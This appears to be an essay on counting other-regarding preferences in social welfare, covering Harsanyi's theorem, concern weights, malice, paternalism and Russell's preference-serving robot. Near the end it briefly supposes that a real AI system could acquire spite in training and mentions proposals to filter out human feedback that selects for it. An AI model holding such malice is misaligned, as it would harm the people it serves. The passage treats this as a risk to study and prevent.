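1. Compare two coin tosses, one between (10, 4) and (0, 0), the other between (10, 0) and (0, 4). In both, Anna's expected utility is 5 and Ben's is 2. Both of them are indifferent, so society must be too.
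2. Society also maximises expected utility, so ½W(10, 4) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(10, 0) + ½W(0, 4), and therefore W(10, 4) = W(10, 0) + W(0, 4).
3. Anna and Ben are also indifferent between (5, 0) for certain and a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 0). So W(5, 0) is half of W(10, 0). The same reasoning with other probabilities shows that W rises in proportion to Anna's utility when Ben's is zero, and in proportion to Ben's when Anna's is zero.
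4. So for any outcome (a, b), W(a, b) = w_A·a + w_B·b, where w_A and w_B are fixed weights.

Step 1 repeats the choice between shared and opposite fates. An individual who dislikes inequality can prefer shared fates without breaking any axiom, but society can't if Anna and Ben are both indifferent. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite philosophers who reject this part of the argument. Some accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but not for lotteries, and others reject the independence axiom, as Diamond's example of the parent with one treat suggests we should.

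The theorem doesn't determine the weights. We can always choose units of utility that make every weight 1, but the theorem doesn't show that those units are a fair way to compare people. Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, reports a related objection from Sen, who argued that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities aren't the right kind of numbers for comparing welfare.

The theorem also leaves open which preferences the utilities should represent. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow the philosopher John Broome in stating it in terms of what is good for each person, not what each person prefers. In their proof, Ann and Bob receive pieces of fruit, and if only Ann's fruit changes, society must follow Ann's ranking because Bob is unaffected. But if the utilities represent preferences and Bob cares what Ann eats, he may object to the change, and then the Pareto principle doesn't require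 society to follow her ranking. So Harsanyi's argument supports adding up people's welfare if the Pareto principle is about welfare, and adding up their full utilities, including their compassion and malice toward others, if it is about everything people want.

### How much each person counts

Suppose we add full utilities. Let each person i have the utility function

U_i = u_i + Σ_(j≠i) c_ij·u_j

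where u_i is i's own welfare and c_ij is i's concern weight for person j. (To keep the sums simple, people care about one another's welfare, not about one another's whole utility.) If we add these functions and collect all the terms that contain u_j, we find that person j's welfare has the weight

w_j = 1 + Σ_(i≠j) c_ij

The 1 comes from j's own utility and the rest from everyone else's feelings about j. So w_j depends on how much concern j receives, whereas Bergstrom's condition was about how much concern each person has for others. Someone who loves everybody therefore raises everyone else's weight but not their own.

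| Person | Concern from others | Weight in the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A child whom four relatives love | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 2 |
| Someone nobody cares about | 0 | 1 |
| Someone whom 100 people hate | 100 × (−0.02) = −2 | −1 |

Suppose a single dose of medicine would raise the child's welfare by 10 or the welfare of the person nobody cares about by 15. Giving it to the child raises the total by 20 and giving it to the other person raises it by 15, so the child gets it. Mori raises the worry that using people's concern for others in this way may favour anyone with many friends or a large family.

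The hated person is in a much worse position. If his welfare falls by 10, his own utility falls by 10, but the utility of each of the 100 people who hate him rises by 0.2. Together they gain 20, so total utility rises by 10. Each of them hates him only mildly, and would give up at most 0.2 units of their own welfare to make him lose 10. If there were only fifty of them, their gains would equal his loss.

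This reverses Parfit's example of the stranger. Total preference satisfaction rises by 10 even if they never find out that he has suffered, while total welfare falls by 10 and nobody feels any better.

The arithmetic treats love and hate alike. A weight of −0.02 enters the sum in the same way as a weight of 0.25, so anyone who wants to keep the relatives' love in the total and leave the hatred out has to find a reason somewhere else. Love and hate do have different effects. If nobody has a negative concern weight, everyone's weight in the total is at least 1, so the total always rises when someone benefits at no cost to others. Love can then only affect who comes first when people's interests conflict, whereas hatred can make a person's suffering count as an improvement. That is a good reason to worry more about hatred. But to call the result wrong, we have to assume that the victim's suffering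 is bad even if many people want it, and nothing in the sum implies this. (Whether to exclude malevolent preferences, or all preferences about other people, is the subject of the next two sections.)

### When double counting makes no difference

Counting a benefit both for the person who receives it and for someone who cares about that person is a mistake if we don't count costs the same way. Suppose Anna and Ben could share a greenhouse that would cost each of them $100 and be worth $80 to each, and each values a dollar for the other at 50 cents. If they build it, each loses $20 and also regrets the other's loss, which is equivalent to losing another $10, so the greenhouse is worth −$30 to each of them. An economist might add half of Ben's $80 benefit to Anna's own, leave out her regret at his $100 cost, and wrongly conclude that the greenhouse is worth $120 to her, which is more than she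 would pay.

Anna's and Ben's weights here are both 1.5, so the total of full utilities is 1.5 times what it would be if neither cared about the other. In general, if everyone receives the same total concern, everyone has the same weight, and double counting doesn't change the ranking of any two outcomes unless that weight is zero or negative.

Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, shows that something similar happens between generations. When the population grows at a constant rate, parents' love for their descendants doesn't change the social ranking in favor of future people, because each generation's concern for its children cancels out with its parents' concern for it. Eden finds that the effect is negligible even with humanity's historical growth rates. In a simple version where everyone has one child and gives that child's welfare a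 weight of 0.25, every generation has a weight of 1.25. This depends on including the preferences of people who have died, as Eden's social welfare function does. If we left them out, people whose parents were dead would have a weight of 1, and their children would still have 1.25.

We might also worry that adding full utilities gives more influence to people who care about more people. A villager who puts a weight of 0.5 on each of 99 neighbours adds a total of 49.5 to her neighbours' weights and 1 to her own. A selfish villager adds only 1 to her own weight. One response is to rescale everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding, which economists call relative utilitarianism.

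Suppose each person's welfare can vary by the same amount and all combinations are possible. After rescaling, a relative who loves the child contributes 0.8 to their own weight and 0.2 to the child's. The child then has a weight of 1.8, while the relative's own weight falls from 1 to 0.8, which is an odd consequence of loving someone. Rescaling doesn't help the hated person much, because it shrinks his enemies' utilities by only about 2%, moving his weight from −1 to −0.96.

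### The Ethical Mirror

With four relatives, or even 100 enemies, other people's feelings supplement each person's own interest, but in a large society they can outweigh it almost completely. Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, show that if social preferences obey the Pareto principle, they must closely mirror people's own ethical views. In their model, as Mori describes it, each person's utility is the sum of a part about their own consumption and a part about how consumption is distributed across society. Any social welfare function that rises with everyone's utility then depends almost entirely on the second part.

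Unanimity alone can have this effect. Suppose, for example, that half of a city's 100,000 people have $100 each and the other half have $1 each. A tax would leave the rich with $64 each and the poor with $16 each, and waste the rest. Everyone values their own money dollar for dollar. They also care slightly about everyone else, valuing each stranger's income at 0.001 times its square root, so they care more about a dollar for someone who has little.

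The tax costs a rich person $36. It also lowers the square root of income from 10 to 8 for each of about 50,000 other rich people, and raises it from 1 to 4 for each of 50,000 poor people. The sum of these square roots rises by about 50,000, which is worth about $50 to the rich person. So each rich person gains about $14 overall. The poor are in favour too, so a society that obeys the Pareto principle has to introduce the tax, although average income falls from $50.50 to $40.

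Each person cares very little about any one stranger. Raising a poor stranger's income from $1 to $16 is worth only 0.3 cents to a rich person. In a village of 1,000 people, the same tax would give each rich person an altruistic gain of about 50 cents, so they would oppose it. The city has enough strangers for the small amounts to add up. The people in this example don't mind inequality where their own money is concerned, but society must be averse to it because they dislike inequality among strangers. Eden and Piacquadio find that this dislike places tight bounds on how much inequality a social welfare function can allow.

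Adding up everyone's preferences gives the same pattern. If each of n people gives everyone else a concern weight of c, each person's weight in the total is 1 + (n − 1)·c. The 1 comes from the person's own preferences, and the rest comes from other people's. If c is 0.001, a person's own preferences supply half of their weight in a town of 1,001 people, and about a thousandth in a city of a million. Giving some people's utilities more weight than others' can't change this for most people, because few people can have a large share of the total.

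These examples assume that concern for each stranger stays the same as the number of strangers grows. The people who would pay as much to save 10 birds as to save 1,000 don't seem to care this way. If everyone had a fixed amount of concern, say 0.5, to divide among all other people, each person's own interest would supply two thirds of their weight in the total, however large the population. So the argument is more convincing for people with a stable ethical view about how society should distribute income than for people who feel vaguely sorry for others.

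If Eden and Piacquadio are right, economists who evaluate taxes need to know how people would divide income among *others*. Bos, Drupp and colleagues give this as one reason to try to measure those preferences in *Equity and Efficiency Tradeoffs in Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026). They ask people how much of their own income they would give up to raise two strangers' incomes, and how much to make those incomes more equal, and then divide the second amount by the first.

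Suppose Anna would pay 20 cents to give Ben and Carla a dollar each, and 10 cents to move a dollar from Ben, who is richer, to Carla. The ratio of the second amount to the first is one half, and together they imply that she values a dollar for Carla at 15 cents and a dollar for Ben at 5. Preliminary results from an experiment with 357 participants in Hamburg and Magdeburg suggest that many people decide partly by where each person ranks in the distribution, but differ greatly in how they weigh equality against total income. These differences matter because the Pareto principle is decisive only where people agree, so the weights given to different people's preferences otherwise determine whose ethical view society reflects.

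### Why society inherits people's paternalism

The same reasoning applies to views about how other people should live. Eden and Piacquadio conclude that if people are paternalistic about one another's choices, a social welfare function that satisfies the Pareto principle must be paternalistic too.

Suppose each of 10,001 people enjoys betting on horses, which adds 1 unit to their welfare, but mildly disapproves of other people's betting, which lowers their utility by 0.001 units for each other person who bets. If the government bans betting, each person loses 1 unit and gains 10 because 10,000 others stop, so everyone prefers a ban, though each would prefer a ban that exempted them. If Ben is the only person who bets, the Pareto principle doesn't settle whether to stop him, because he objects. But he gains only 1 unit from betting and the others lose 10 in total, so adding utilities still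 favours stopping him.

People usually defend paternalism by arguing that someone like Ben misjudges his own interests. On Eden and Piacquadio's rationale, society has a reason to stop Ben even if he knows exactly what is good for him, because so many other people want him to stop. Attitudes to risk can also give society a reason to intervene. In Mori's example, a passenger and society both want the passenger to avoid injury, but society is more cautious and makes the passenger wear a seat belt. If most people are more cautious for others than for themselves, as they often are in decisions about health, a total of full utilities will reflect their caution for others.

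Adding up everyone's preferences may be acceptable for seat belts, but it would also let a majority with mild religious disapproval override how a few people want to live in private. Mori therefore drops the Pareto principle and proves a nearly opposite result, in which society defers to each person about their own outcomes.

Mori notes that people may give less weight to others because of race, gender or class, and that a rule that relies on their concern for others will then do so too. Both Mori's own rule and relative utilitarianism have this problem. If we read such rules as a rough description of how legislatures already respond to voters, the problem also suggests a reason to have courts and a constitution that respond less directly.

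### When more altruism makes things worse

People's concern for others affects what they do as well as how we evaluate outcomes. In *The Value of Limited Altruism*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1998) show that caring more about others doesn't always raise total welfare. They measure outcomes by the unweighted sum of everyone's welfare, and examine what happens when a decision-maker gives other groups more weight, though still less than her own group.

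With only two groups, more altruism can't lower total welfare. If raising Anna's concern weight for Ben from 0.2 to 0.6 changes her choice, the new choice must be better for Ben and worse for her own welfare. She accepts it because 0.6 times his gain is at least as large as her loss, so his gain is larger than her loss and total welfare rises.

With three groups, the argument fails. Suppose Anna is dividing $190 and gives weights of 1 to her family, 0.8 to her friends and 0.1 to strangers. If each group's welfare is the logarithm of its money, she divides the money in proportion to the weights: $100, $80 and $10. If she then grows fonder of her friends and raises their weight to 0.9, the amounts become $95, $85.50 and $9.50. Her friends gain about 7%, but her family and the strangers each lose 5%. With logarithms, equal percentage changes matter equally to every group, so total welfare falls.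 Blackorby and colleagues show that in problems like this one, where someone divides a fixed amount, raising the *lowest* weight always helps, and some altruism is always better than none.

In other problems, some altruism can be worse than none. Suppose Anna has to appoint the village doctor.

| | Anna's welfare | Her friend's welfare | Other villagers' welfare | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
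| Appoint the best candidate | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Appoint her friend | 9 | 4 | 0 | 13 |

If Anna is selfish, she appoints the best candidate, because she might fall ill herself. If she gives her friend a weight of 0.5 and the other villagers a weight of 0.01, appointing the best candidate is worth 10.2 to her and appointing her friend is worth 11. She therefore appoints her friend, which leaves the villagers worse off than if she had cared only about herself. If she were impartial and gave everyone a weight of 1, she would also appoint the best candidate.

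Blackorby and colleagues suggest another way to describe people who will sacrifice only so much. Such a person could count everyone equally but refuse to let her own welfare fall below some level. If Anna refuses to go below 9, she still appoints the best candidate. If she later accepts a lower limit, her choices may improve total welfare and can't reduce it.

In *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*, Corts (2006) uses game theory to show that altruists can also face coordination problems that selfish people don't have. Suppose Anna and Ben have each brought the lunch they like best, and each can eat it or give it to the other. If both eat their own, each gets 3 units of welfare. If they swap, each gets 2. If only one gives, the giver gets 0 and the other gets 3. Selfish people would eat their own lunches. People who care equally about both would also do best that way, but they can get stuck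 swapping, because if Anna expects Ben to give her his lunch, she will give him hers so that he isn't left with nothing.

Corts's other result is that people who care about others, but care more about themselves, can make choices that produce a lower total than selfish choices would, even when there is no coordination problem. In a version of the garden example, Ben decides in spring whether to look after his vegetables, and Anna decides in autumn whether to give him some of hers.

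- If he works and she gives him nothing, her welfare is 10 and his is 6. (He needs no help, and giving him any would cost her more than she'd think it was worth.)
- If he takes the summer off and she gives him nothing, her welfare is 10 and his is 1.
- If he takes the summer off and she helps him, her welfare is 7 and his is 8.

A selfish Anna wouldn't help, so a selfish Ben works, and their total welfare is 16. Now suppose each gives the other's welfare a weight of 0.5. If Ben takes the summer off, Anna prefers to help, since 7 + 4 is more than 10 + 0.5. Ben can predict this, so he takes the summer off, because he prefers getting help (8 + 3.5) to working (6 + 5). Total welfare falls to 15. If they cared about each other as much as about themselves, Ben would work, because he would mind Anna's loss as much as she does.

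The sum of their *full* utilities is 22.5 when they half care about each other and Ben is lazy, compared with 16 when they are selfish and he works. This doesn't mean that caring has improved things, because the two totals represent different preferences, and 22.5 is larger because we added a term to each person's utility function. We can use a total of full utilities to rank outcomes for people with given concerns, but not to judge whether it would be better for them to have different concerns.

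### The case for counting everything

The main argument for counting other-regarding preferences is that people have them, and a theory that ignores them will sometimes oppose what everyone involved wants. Suppose four relatives can pay for a child's education. It would raise the child's welfare by 5 and lower each relative's by 2, so total welfare would fall by 3. But each relative has a concern weight of 0.5 for the child, so they count the child's gain as 2.5, which is more than the 2 they lose. All five want the child to have the education, yet a utilitarian who adds up only welfare has to say it would be better if the child didn't get it.

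People also vote for what they think is good for others. Mori describes a wealthy person who supports higher taxes on the wealthy out of concern for fairness. If we look only at consumption, the tax is simply a loss for this person. It seems presumptuous for an economist to tell someone who has thought about a policy, knows what it will cost and wants it anyway that the policy makes things worse as far as they are concerned. (A defender of adding welfare can reply that the tax does make them worse off, and that they have chosen to accept this.)

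Widely hated people are the obvious problem for this view. One reply is that such people are rare. In the experiments described earlier, about 90% of students in Zurich put a positive weight on a stranger's payoff. If 900 people wish someone well with a weight of 0.02 and 100 wish him ill with a weight of −0.02, his weight in the total is 1 + 18 − 2 = 17. But people who need protection from others' malice often belong to groups that a majority dislikes, so average goodwill toward strangers doesn't help them.

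Another reply is to choose different weights, which Harsanyi's theorem allows. If we multiply the hated person's own utility by 3 before adding, his welfare has a weight of 3 − 2 = 1, and the total no longer rises when he suffers. This can protect one victim, but it doesn't work when hatred is mutual. Suppose each person in two groups of 100 has a concern weight of −0.02 for every member of the other group. To protect everyone, we would have to give each group's members more than twice the average weight of the other group, which is impossible with positive weights.

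If all 200 people in this society lose 1 unit of welfare, each person gains 2 from the other group's losses, which outweighs their own loss of 1. Everyone therefore prefers this outcome, and the Pareto principle, applied to all their preferences, requires society to prefer it too. The argument from unanimity is persuasive when relatives want to educate a child, but here it would lead a government to make every citizen worse off at their own request. Someone who wants to respect the relatives' wishes but refuse this request has to judge the two kinds of preference by something other than how many people hold them and how strongly.

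## Should malevolent preferences be left out while benevolent ones are kept?

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up people's utilities, but he didn't want to count every preference. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and Beyond*, he proposed leaving out "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He would still count people's special concern for their families and friends.

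Under this rule, each negative concern weight counts as zero and each positive one counts in full, so person j's welfare has the weight

w_j = 1 + Σ_(i≠j) max(c_ij, 0)

The child whom four relatives love still has a weight of 2. The weight of the man whom 100 people hate rises from −1 to 1, the same as that of someone nobody cares about. In the society of two hostile groups, a loss of 1 unit for each of the 200 people now lowers the total by 200 instead of raising it by 200.

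In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) points out that however heavily we discount malice, enough persecutors can still outweigh their victims unless we exclude it completely. If malice counted at a tenth of its strength, 100 people with concern weights of −0.02 would only reduce the hated man's weight to 0.8, but 500 would reduce it to zero.

### The argument from goodwill

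Harsanyi's proposal seems to conflict with his own principle of "preference autonomy", which holds that only a person's own wants can determine what is good for that person. He had already qualified this principle by distinguishing people's manifest preferences, which their behaviour reveals, from their true preferences. These are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. Only true preferences enter the social total. If Anna hates Ben because she wrongly believes he poisoned her dog, her hatred already drops out. But Harsanyi accepted that someone could be malicious while knowing all the facts, so he needed a further argument:

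1. All our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy.
2. So Anna's preferences have a moral claim on us only if goodwill towards her would lead us to satisfy them.
3. No amount of goodwill towards Anna can oblige us to help her hurt Ben out of sheer malice.
4. So her malicious preferences have no claim on us.
5. The social total should include only preferences that have such a claim, so it should leave these out.

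Harsanyi's essay does not state steps 2 and 5, but its argument depends on them. The same reasoning supports keeping benevolent preferences. If Anna wants to help Ben, goodwill towards Anna gives us one reason to assist her, and goodwill towards Ben gives us another.

The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. Even if we have no obligation to help Anna hurt Ben, it doesn't follow that her wish counts for nothing. Someone with goodwill towards both of them could think that her satisfaction would be good in itself but heavily outweighed by his suffering. Harsanyi needs the stronger claim that goodwill towards a person doesn't extend to that person's malice at all. This is plausible, since a mother whose son enjoys tormenting a classmate can love him as much as ever without finding any consolation in his enjoyment. But a utilitarian who thinks all satisfaction is good can reject the claim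 without contradiction.

The exclusion doesn't follow from Harsanyi's two arguments for utilitarianism either. In the first, Anna imagines an equal chance of being anyone, with that person's tastes, so the tastes she considers include those of a sadist who wants his victim to suffer. The second, his theorem, relies on the Pareto principle. If that principle covered malicious preferences, society would have to grant the two hostile groups their wish for everyone to lose, so the principle can cover only the preferences that remain after the exclusion.

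Critics can therefore object that excluding antisocial preferences brings in a moral standard that isn't itself a preference. That's true, and Harsanyi more or less says so at the end of the essay, where he concedes that reason alone can't commit anyone to a humanitarian morality. But the objection applies to any way of adding up preferences, because the rule that everyone's preferences count equally isn't a preference either, and many people would reject it. A more specific complaint is that Harsanyi gave no test for which preferences are antisocial, even though he regrets in a footnote that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought we need to respect only people's legitimate interests, offered no clear criterion of legitimacy.

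### Smart's deluded sadist

Another of Harsanyi's footnotes cites the philosopher J. J. C. Smart for the opposite view. In his half of *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams 1973), Smart imagines a universe whose only sentient being falsely believes that others exist and are in terrible pain, and is delighted by this. He compares this universe with an empty one, and with one whose only inhabitant has the same false beliefs but grieves over them. Smart prefers the universe with the sadist, who is happy and has nobody to harm.

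Smart expects readers to find this repugnant and offers an explanation. If we had received an electric shock whenever we tasted cheese as children, we would now find the taste itself disgusting. Sadists in our world always do harm, so we come to dislike sadism itself. If a sadist's schemes always backfired and did other people a lot of good, we would feel better disposed towards them. Smart thinks a pleasure is bad only if it harms someone, though he doesn't much mind if others disagree, because in every actual case there are enough practical reasons to condemn sadism.

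Smart's example is about pleasure rather than preference. The sadist wants other people to suffer and enjoys believing that they do, but nobody is suffering, so he doesn't get what he wants. Harsanyi's argument doesn't obviously apply here, because there is no third person for anyone to help him hurt. Someone could therefore agree with Smart's ranking of the three universes and still exclude malicious preferences that have victims.

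But excluding malevolent preferences also creates a problem in the real world, because the pleasure and distress people feel about others still count. If Anna's concern weight for Ben is set to zero, u_A still includes her pleasure in gloating and any disgust she feels at the sight of him. Bernard Williams, who wrote the other half of the book, described a majority so prejudiced that they find it very disagreeable even to know that a minority is present. Suppose that each of the 100 people who hate the man in the earlier example suffers 0.2 units of real distress because he lives nearby, and that expelling him would lower his own welfare by 10. Expelling him then raises total welfare by 10, even though the sum includes no malevolent preferences.

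To protect him, we would have to leave out the distress as well. Williams suggested that a utilitarian could ignore any discomfort that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. This would cover disgust that comes from a racist theory, but it's less clear whether it would cover disgust that isn't based on any theory.

### Hare's reply that practice takes care of it

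Hare was willing to count malicious desires at full strength. According to Chang, Hare conceded that if a Nazi's desire not to have Jews around were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering it caused, it ought to be satisfied. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that intense.

Hare's defence relies on two levels of moral thinking. In everyday life people need principles that are simple enough to teach and firm enough to hold under stress, such as a flat refusal to indulge cruelty. With full knowledge and plenty of time, they could work out which action would best satisfy everyone's desires. Hare thought our horror at the Nazi example comes from the everyday principles, which weren't designed for far-fetched cases, so it isn't evidence against utilitarianism. He added that in all actual cases it is better to push institutions towards the abandonment of harmful pleasures,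 and to hope that the people who enjoy them will soon change.

The example doesn't depend on fantastic desires, however. Chang replies that each persecutor's desire can be as weak as we like if there are enough persecutors, and Harsanyi said much the same to Hare in 1988. In the case of the hated man, 100 people with very mild ill will were enough. Chang also grants that our intuitions about unusual cases might be mistaken, but argues that Hare hasn't shown that they are. Even with all the facts and time to think, we could still conclude that the source of a satisfaction matters as well as its strength. As for the hope that persecutors will change, Chang answers that we would still oppose genocide if we knew that the majority's hatred was permanent.

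In a less extreme case from ordinary politics, the satisfaction that an immigration restriction gives to xenophobes could decide the matter if the other arguments for and against it are evenly balanced. Hare's practical advice is useful here even to someone who thinks malicious satisfaction has some value, because a government that never acts on malice gives people less reason to cultivate it. Courts sometimes follow a similar rule. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state couldn't deny a divorced mother custody of her child because of her interracial remarriage. The court accepted that private biases may be outside the reach of the law, but held that the law can't give them effect. Unlike Hare's conclusion, which ultimately depends on how many people share the bias, this rule applies regardless of their number.

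### Mill on the thief and the purse

John Stuart Mill, though a utilitarian, didn't think that all feelings about other people deserve equal weight. In *On Liberty* (1859), he considers a religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding other people's religious feelings, retorts that they disregard his by persisting in their "abominable worship". Mill answers that there is no parity between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone who is offended that he holds it. He compares the two to an owner's desire to keep a purse and a thief's desire to take it.

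This supports ignoring the bigot, but on different grounds from Harsanyi's. Mill asks whose business an opinion is, not whether the offended person is malicious, so his reply would apply equally to someone who objects to a neighbour's worship out of a sincere wish to save the neighbour's soul, which is a benevolent preference. The comparison with the purse persuades us because we already believe the purse belongs to its owner. Sen and Williams similarly connect the point to rights in their introduction. Someone may not want to read a certain book, and may want even more strongly that another person not read it. The strength of the second desire doesn't make it morally more important, because it concerns what somebody else reads.

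### Goodin's filters

A utilitarian who considers only how much utility each person has can't take any of this into account. Sen illustrated the problem with two people and three situations, and the table adds numbers to his example. Compared with the starting point, the poorer person gains as much utility, and the richer one loses as much, when the government lets the poorer person torture the richer for fun as when it taxes the richer person to help the poorer.

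| | Poorer person | Richer person | Total | Total without sadism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 4 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Redistribution | 8 | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| Torture | 8 | 7 | 15 | 11 |

The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Laundering Preferences* (1986), uses a similar contrast between feeding a starving person and indulging that person's sadism. He recommends "input filters", which exclude certain kinds of preference before any are added up. He tries to justify the filters in a way that still respects what people want, partly by arguing that people would disown some of their own preferences. If Anna is ashamed of her spite towards Ben and wishes she could be rid of it, ignoring it respects her wishes on the whole, without imposing an outside standard on her.

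Leaving out the preferences people are ashamed of is an attractive way to treat someone who is ashamed of her malice, but it does nothing about someone who is proud of it. Hare's fanatic, who thinks that heretics should burn even if he turns out to be one, wouldn't disown his preference. People also disown benevolent preferences. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has been taught that helping Jim escape from slavery is wicked, and he is ashamed of wanting to do it. Filtering by shame would remove Huck's kindness and keep the convictions of a confident slave owner. So we can't use shame to separate malevolence from benevolence without first deciding which feelings people *should* be ashamed of.

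### Envy and resentment as complaints

Envy and resentment, two of the items on Harsanyi's list, often involve a complaint about unfairness. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, leaving out Anna's envy means setting α to zero. Her utility from accepting $2 of Ben's $10, an offer she refused earlier, would rise from −2.8 to 2. The social total would then count this split as a benefit to Anna, even though she would give up $2 to prevent it.

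Harsanyi could reply that the unfairness should count directly, not through Anna's resentment of it. If an employer pays Ben half as much as a colleague for the same work, his lower income already reduces the total. But that reduction reflects only his having less money. Ben's complaint is that he has been treated worse than someone else, and Harsanyi's theory has no other way to count that.

It seems better to exclude only sadism and malice. A person who would be just as content to catch up as to see the other brought down doesn't want harm for its own sake. Many of the people who burned money in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment may have had this kind of grievance, but the students in the joy-of-destruction game had none. The narrower exclusion would keep a resentful person's wish to be treated fairly, but still leave out a wish for the other to suffer once the unfairness had gone.

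### Malice in disguise

If malicious preferences don't count, people who have them will describe them as something else. If Anna wants to hurt Ben, she can say that his garden attracts rats. Townspeople who dislike foreigners can say they are worried about wages. Harsanyi wanted to exclude only *clearly* antisocial preferences, so his rule would still count many of these disguised ones.

This is less of a problem when the excuse is a claim about facts. If clearing the garden would really rid the street of rats, that benefits everyone who lives there and should count even if Anna mentions it only because she hates Ben. If there are no rats, her claim adds nothing to the total. We can also offer to deal with the rats another way and see whether she loses interest.

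Malice is much harder to filter out when the excuse for it is itself a preference. Suppose people say they simply like the traditional character of their neighbourhood. Some mean the architecture, others mean the absence of a minority, and many probably couldn't say how much of each they mean. Counting all of these preferences would let in a good deal of malice, but dismissing them all would ignore the people who care about old buildings, and might tempt officials to find malice in any view the government disliked.

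### Are malicious people still treated as equals?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that ignoring some of people's preferences undercounts the people who have them. He was criticising Dworkin's proposal to exclude all preferences about others (discussed in the next section), but his objection also applies to Harsanyi. If hating Ben is the most important thing in Anna's life, excluding malevolent preferences ignores more of what matters to her than of what matters to a neighbour with no enemies.

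Harsanyi answers that a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". Anna's health, income and friendships still count as much as anybody's, and excluding malevolent preferences also protects her from people who hate her. Counting her hatred of Ben wouldn't be neutral, because any weight it received would reduce the weight given to his welfare. Equal treatment could mean giving equal weight to each preference or to each person's welfare, and where there is malice we can't do both. Equal weight for welfare seems the better reading, because a man isn't being treated as an equal if his suffering counts as an improvement, even if his objection to it is counted too.

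### Letting people correct one another

Some theories avoid the question by assuming that nobody is malicious. Mori's proposed way of weighting people's welfare, for example, requires everyone to have at least a little positive concern for everyone else. Segal and Zhou (2026), in *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*, instead let people disagree about which preferences should count. They note that people may be unwilling to accept preferences they regard as wrong because these lead to outcomes that are harmful to them or others, inefficient or morally unacceptable. But the same people may be willing to compromise with those who think society should accept such preferences even though they are wrong.

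Segal and Zhou describe two ways to reach a compromise. In one, each member of society corrects everybody's preferences and combines the results, and society then combines these verdicts. In the other, society combines everyone's opinions about how to correct each person's preferences, and then combines the corrected preferences.

Suppose a town has 1,000 residents. As before, 100 of them hate one man with a concern weight of −0.02, and a proposal would lower his welfare by 10. The 100 would count their own hatred in full, and the other 900, including the man himself, would count it as zero. If we use simple averages and sums, the two methods work like this:

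- Each of the 100 calculates that the proposal raises the total by 10 (a gain of 20 minus a loss of 10), and each of the 900 that it lowers the total by 10. The average verdict is −8.
- Each hater gains 0.2 from the proposal. A tenth of the town would count this gain in full and the rest wouldn't count it, so it counts as 0.02. For all 100 haters this comes to 2, and subtracting the man's loss of 10 again gives −8.

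The answers agree because we can add the numbers in either order. Segal and Zhou prove conversely that if the two methods always give the same social ranking, the rule must be a sum of functions of the corrected utilities.

Under this compromise, the man's safety depends on what his neighbours think about malice. If he lived in a village with only the 100 people who hate him, the average verdict would be about +9.8 and the proposal would go ahead. The compromise may be a fair way to settle disagreements about whether a taste is wrong or merely odd, but it protects people least where hatred is most common.

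### Russell's robot

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) considers the problem for machines designed only to satisfy human preferences. He imagines a robot, Robbie, that maximises the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities. Russell calls the concern weight a "caring factor", and a negative one "negative altruism". He follows Harsanyi in thinking that Robbie should ignore negative altruism, and considers this a reasonable place for designers to depart, cautiously, from neutrality between preferences. Robbie can learn that Alice wants Bob to suffer without adopting his suffering as a goal.

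Russell thinks that negative altruism comes less from sadism than from envy and from pride in being ahead of others. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about meeting a farmer in Bangladesh after a major flood. The farmer had lost his house, his fields, his animals and one of his children, but said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

Envy and pride are hard to remove because they can cancel out genuine concern. Suppose that Alice has a caring factor c, and that she also values each unit by which she is ahead of Bob, and minds each unit by which she is behind, with a strength of e. Writing w_A and w_B for their well-being, her utility is

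U_A = w_A + c·w_B + e·(w_A − w_B) = (1 + e)·w_A + (c − e)·w_B

If c is 0.5 and e is 0.3, this comes to 1.3·w_A + 0.2·w_B. Alice will make the same choices as a woman with no envy or pride and a caring factor of about 0.15. If Robbie's task is to leave out envy and pride, it should count Alice's concern for Bob as 0.5 and the other woman's as 0.15, but it can't tell the two women apart by watching these choices. If e were 0.7, Alice would look malicious, although she cares about Bob as much as before.

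Russell also worries that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem, and are so common that ignoring them could have large effects nobody has thought through. His later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* still lists the preferences of evil individuals among the open problems for machines that serve more than one person. Another approach would be to make people less malicious through educational and social reforms. Russell considers this, but urges extreme caution about engineering preferences on a global scale.

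Robbie has no malice of its own, but a real AI system might acquire some in training. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests filtering out human feedback that could select for spite. It acknowledges that less spiteful systems might be easier for others to exploit, but doesn't currently think this makes the filtering a bad idea.

### What it costs to keep benevolence

Keeping benevolent preferences in the total can also leave kind people with less. Suppose Robbie has $100 to divide between Alice, who is completely selfish, and Bob, who has a caring factor of 0.5 for her, and that each person's well-being is the logarithm of their money. Alice's well-being then has a weight of 1.5 in the total and Bob's has a weight of 1, so Robbie gives her $60 and him $40. If Bob had been selfish too, each would have received $50.

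Russell acknowledges that this may seem grossly unfair, but replies that Bob would be at peace with it and would even resist a transfer from Alice to himself. That can't be right in this example, because Bob would most like to have about $67. More generally, if a small transfer from Alice to Bob would lower both their utilities, a small transfer the other way would normally raise both, and Robbie would already have made it. Bob is less unhappy about the division than a selfish man would be, but he would still prefer a larger share.

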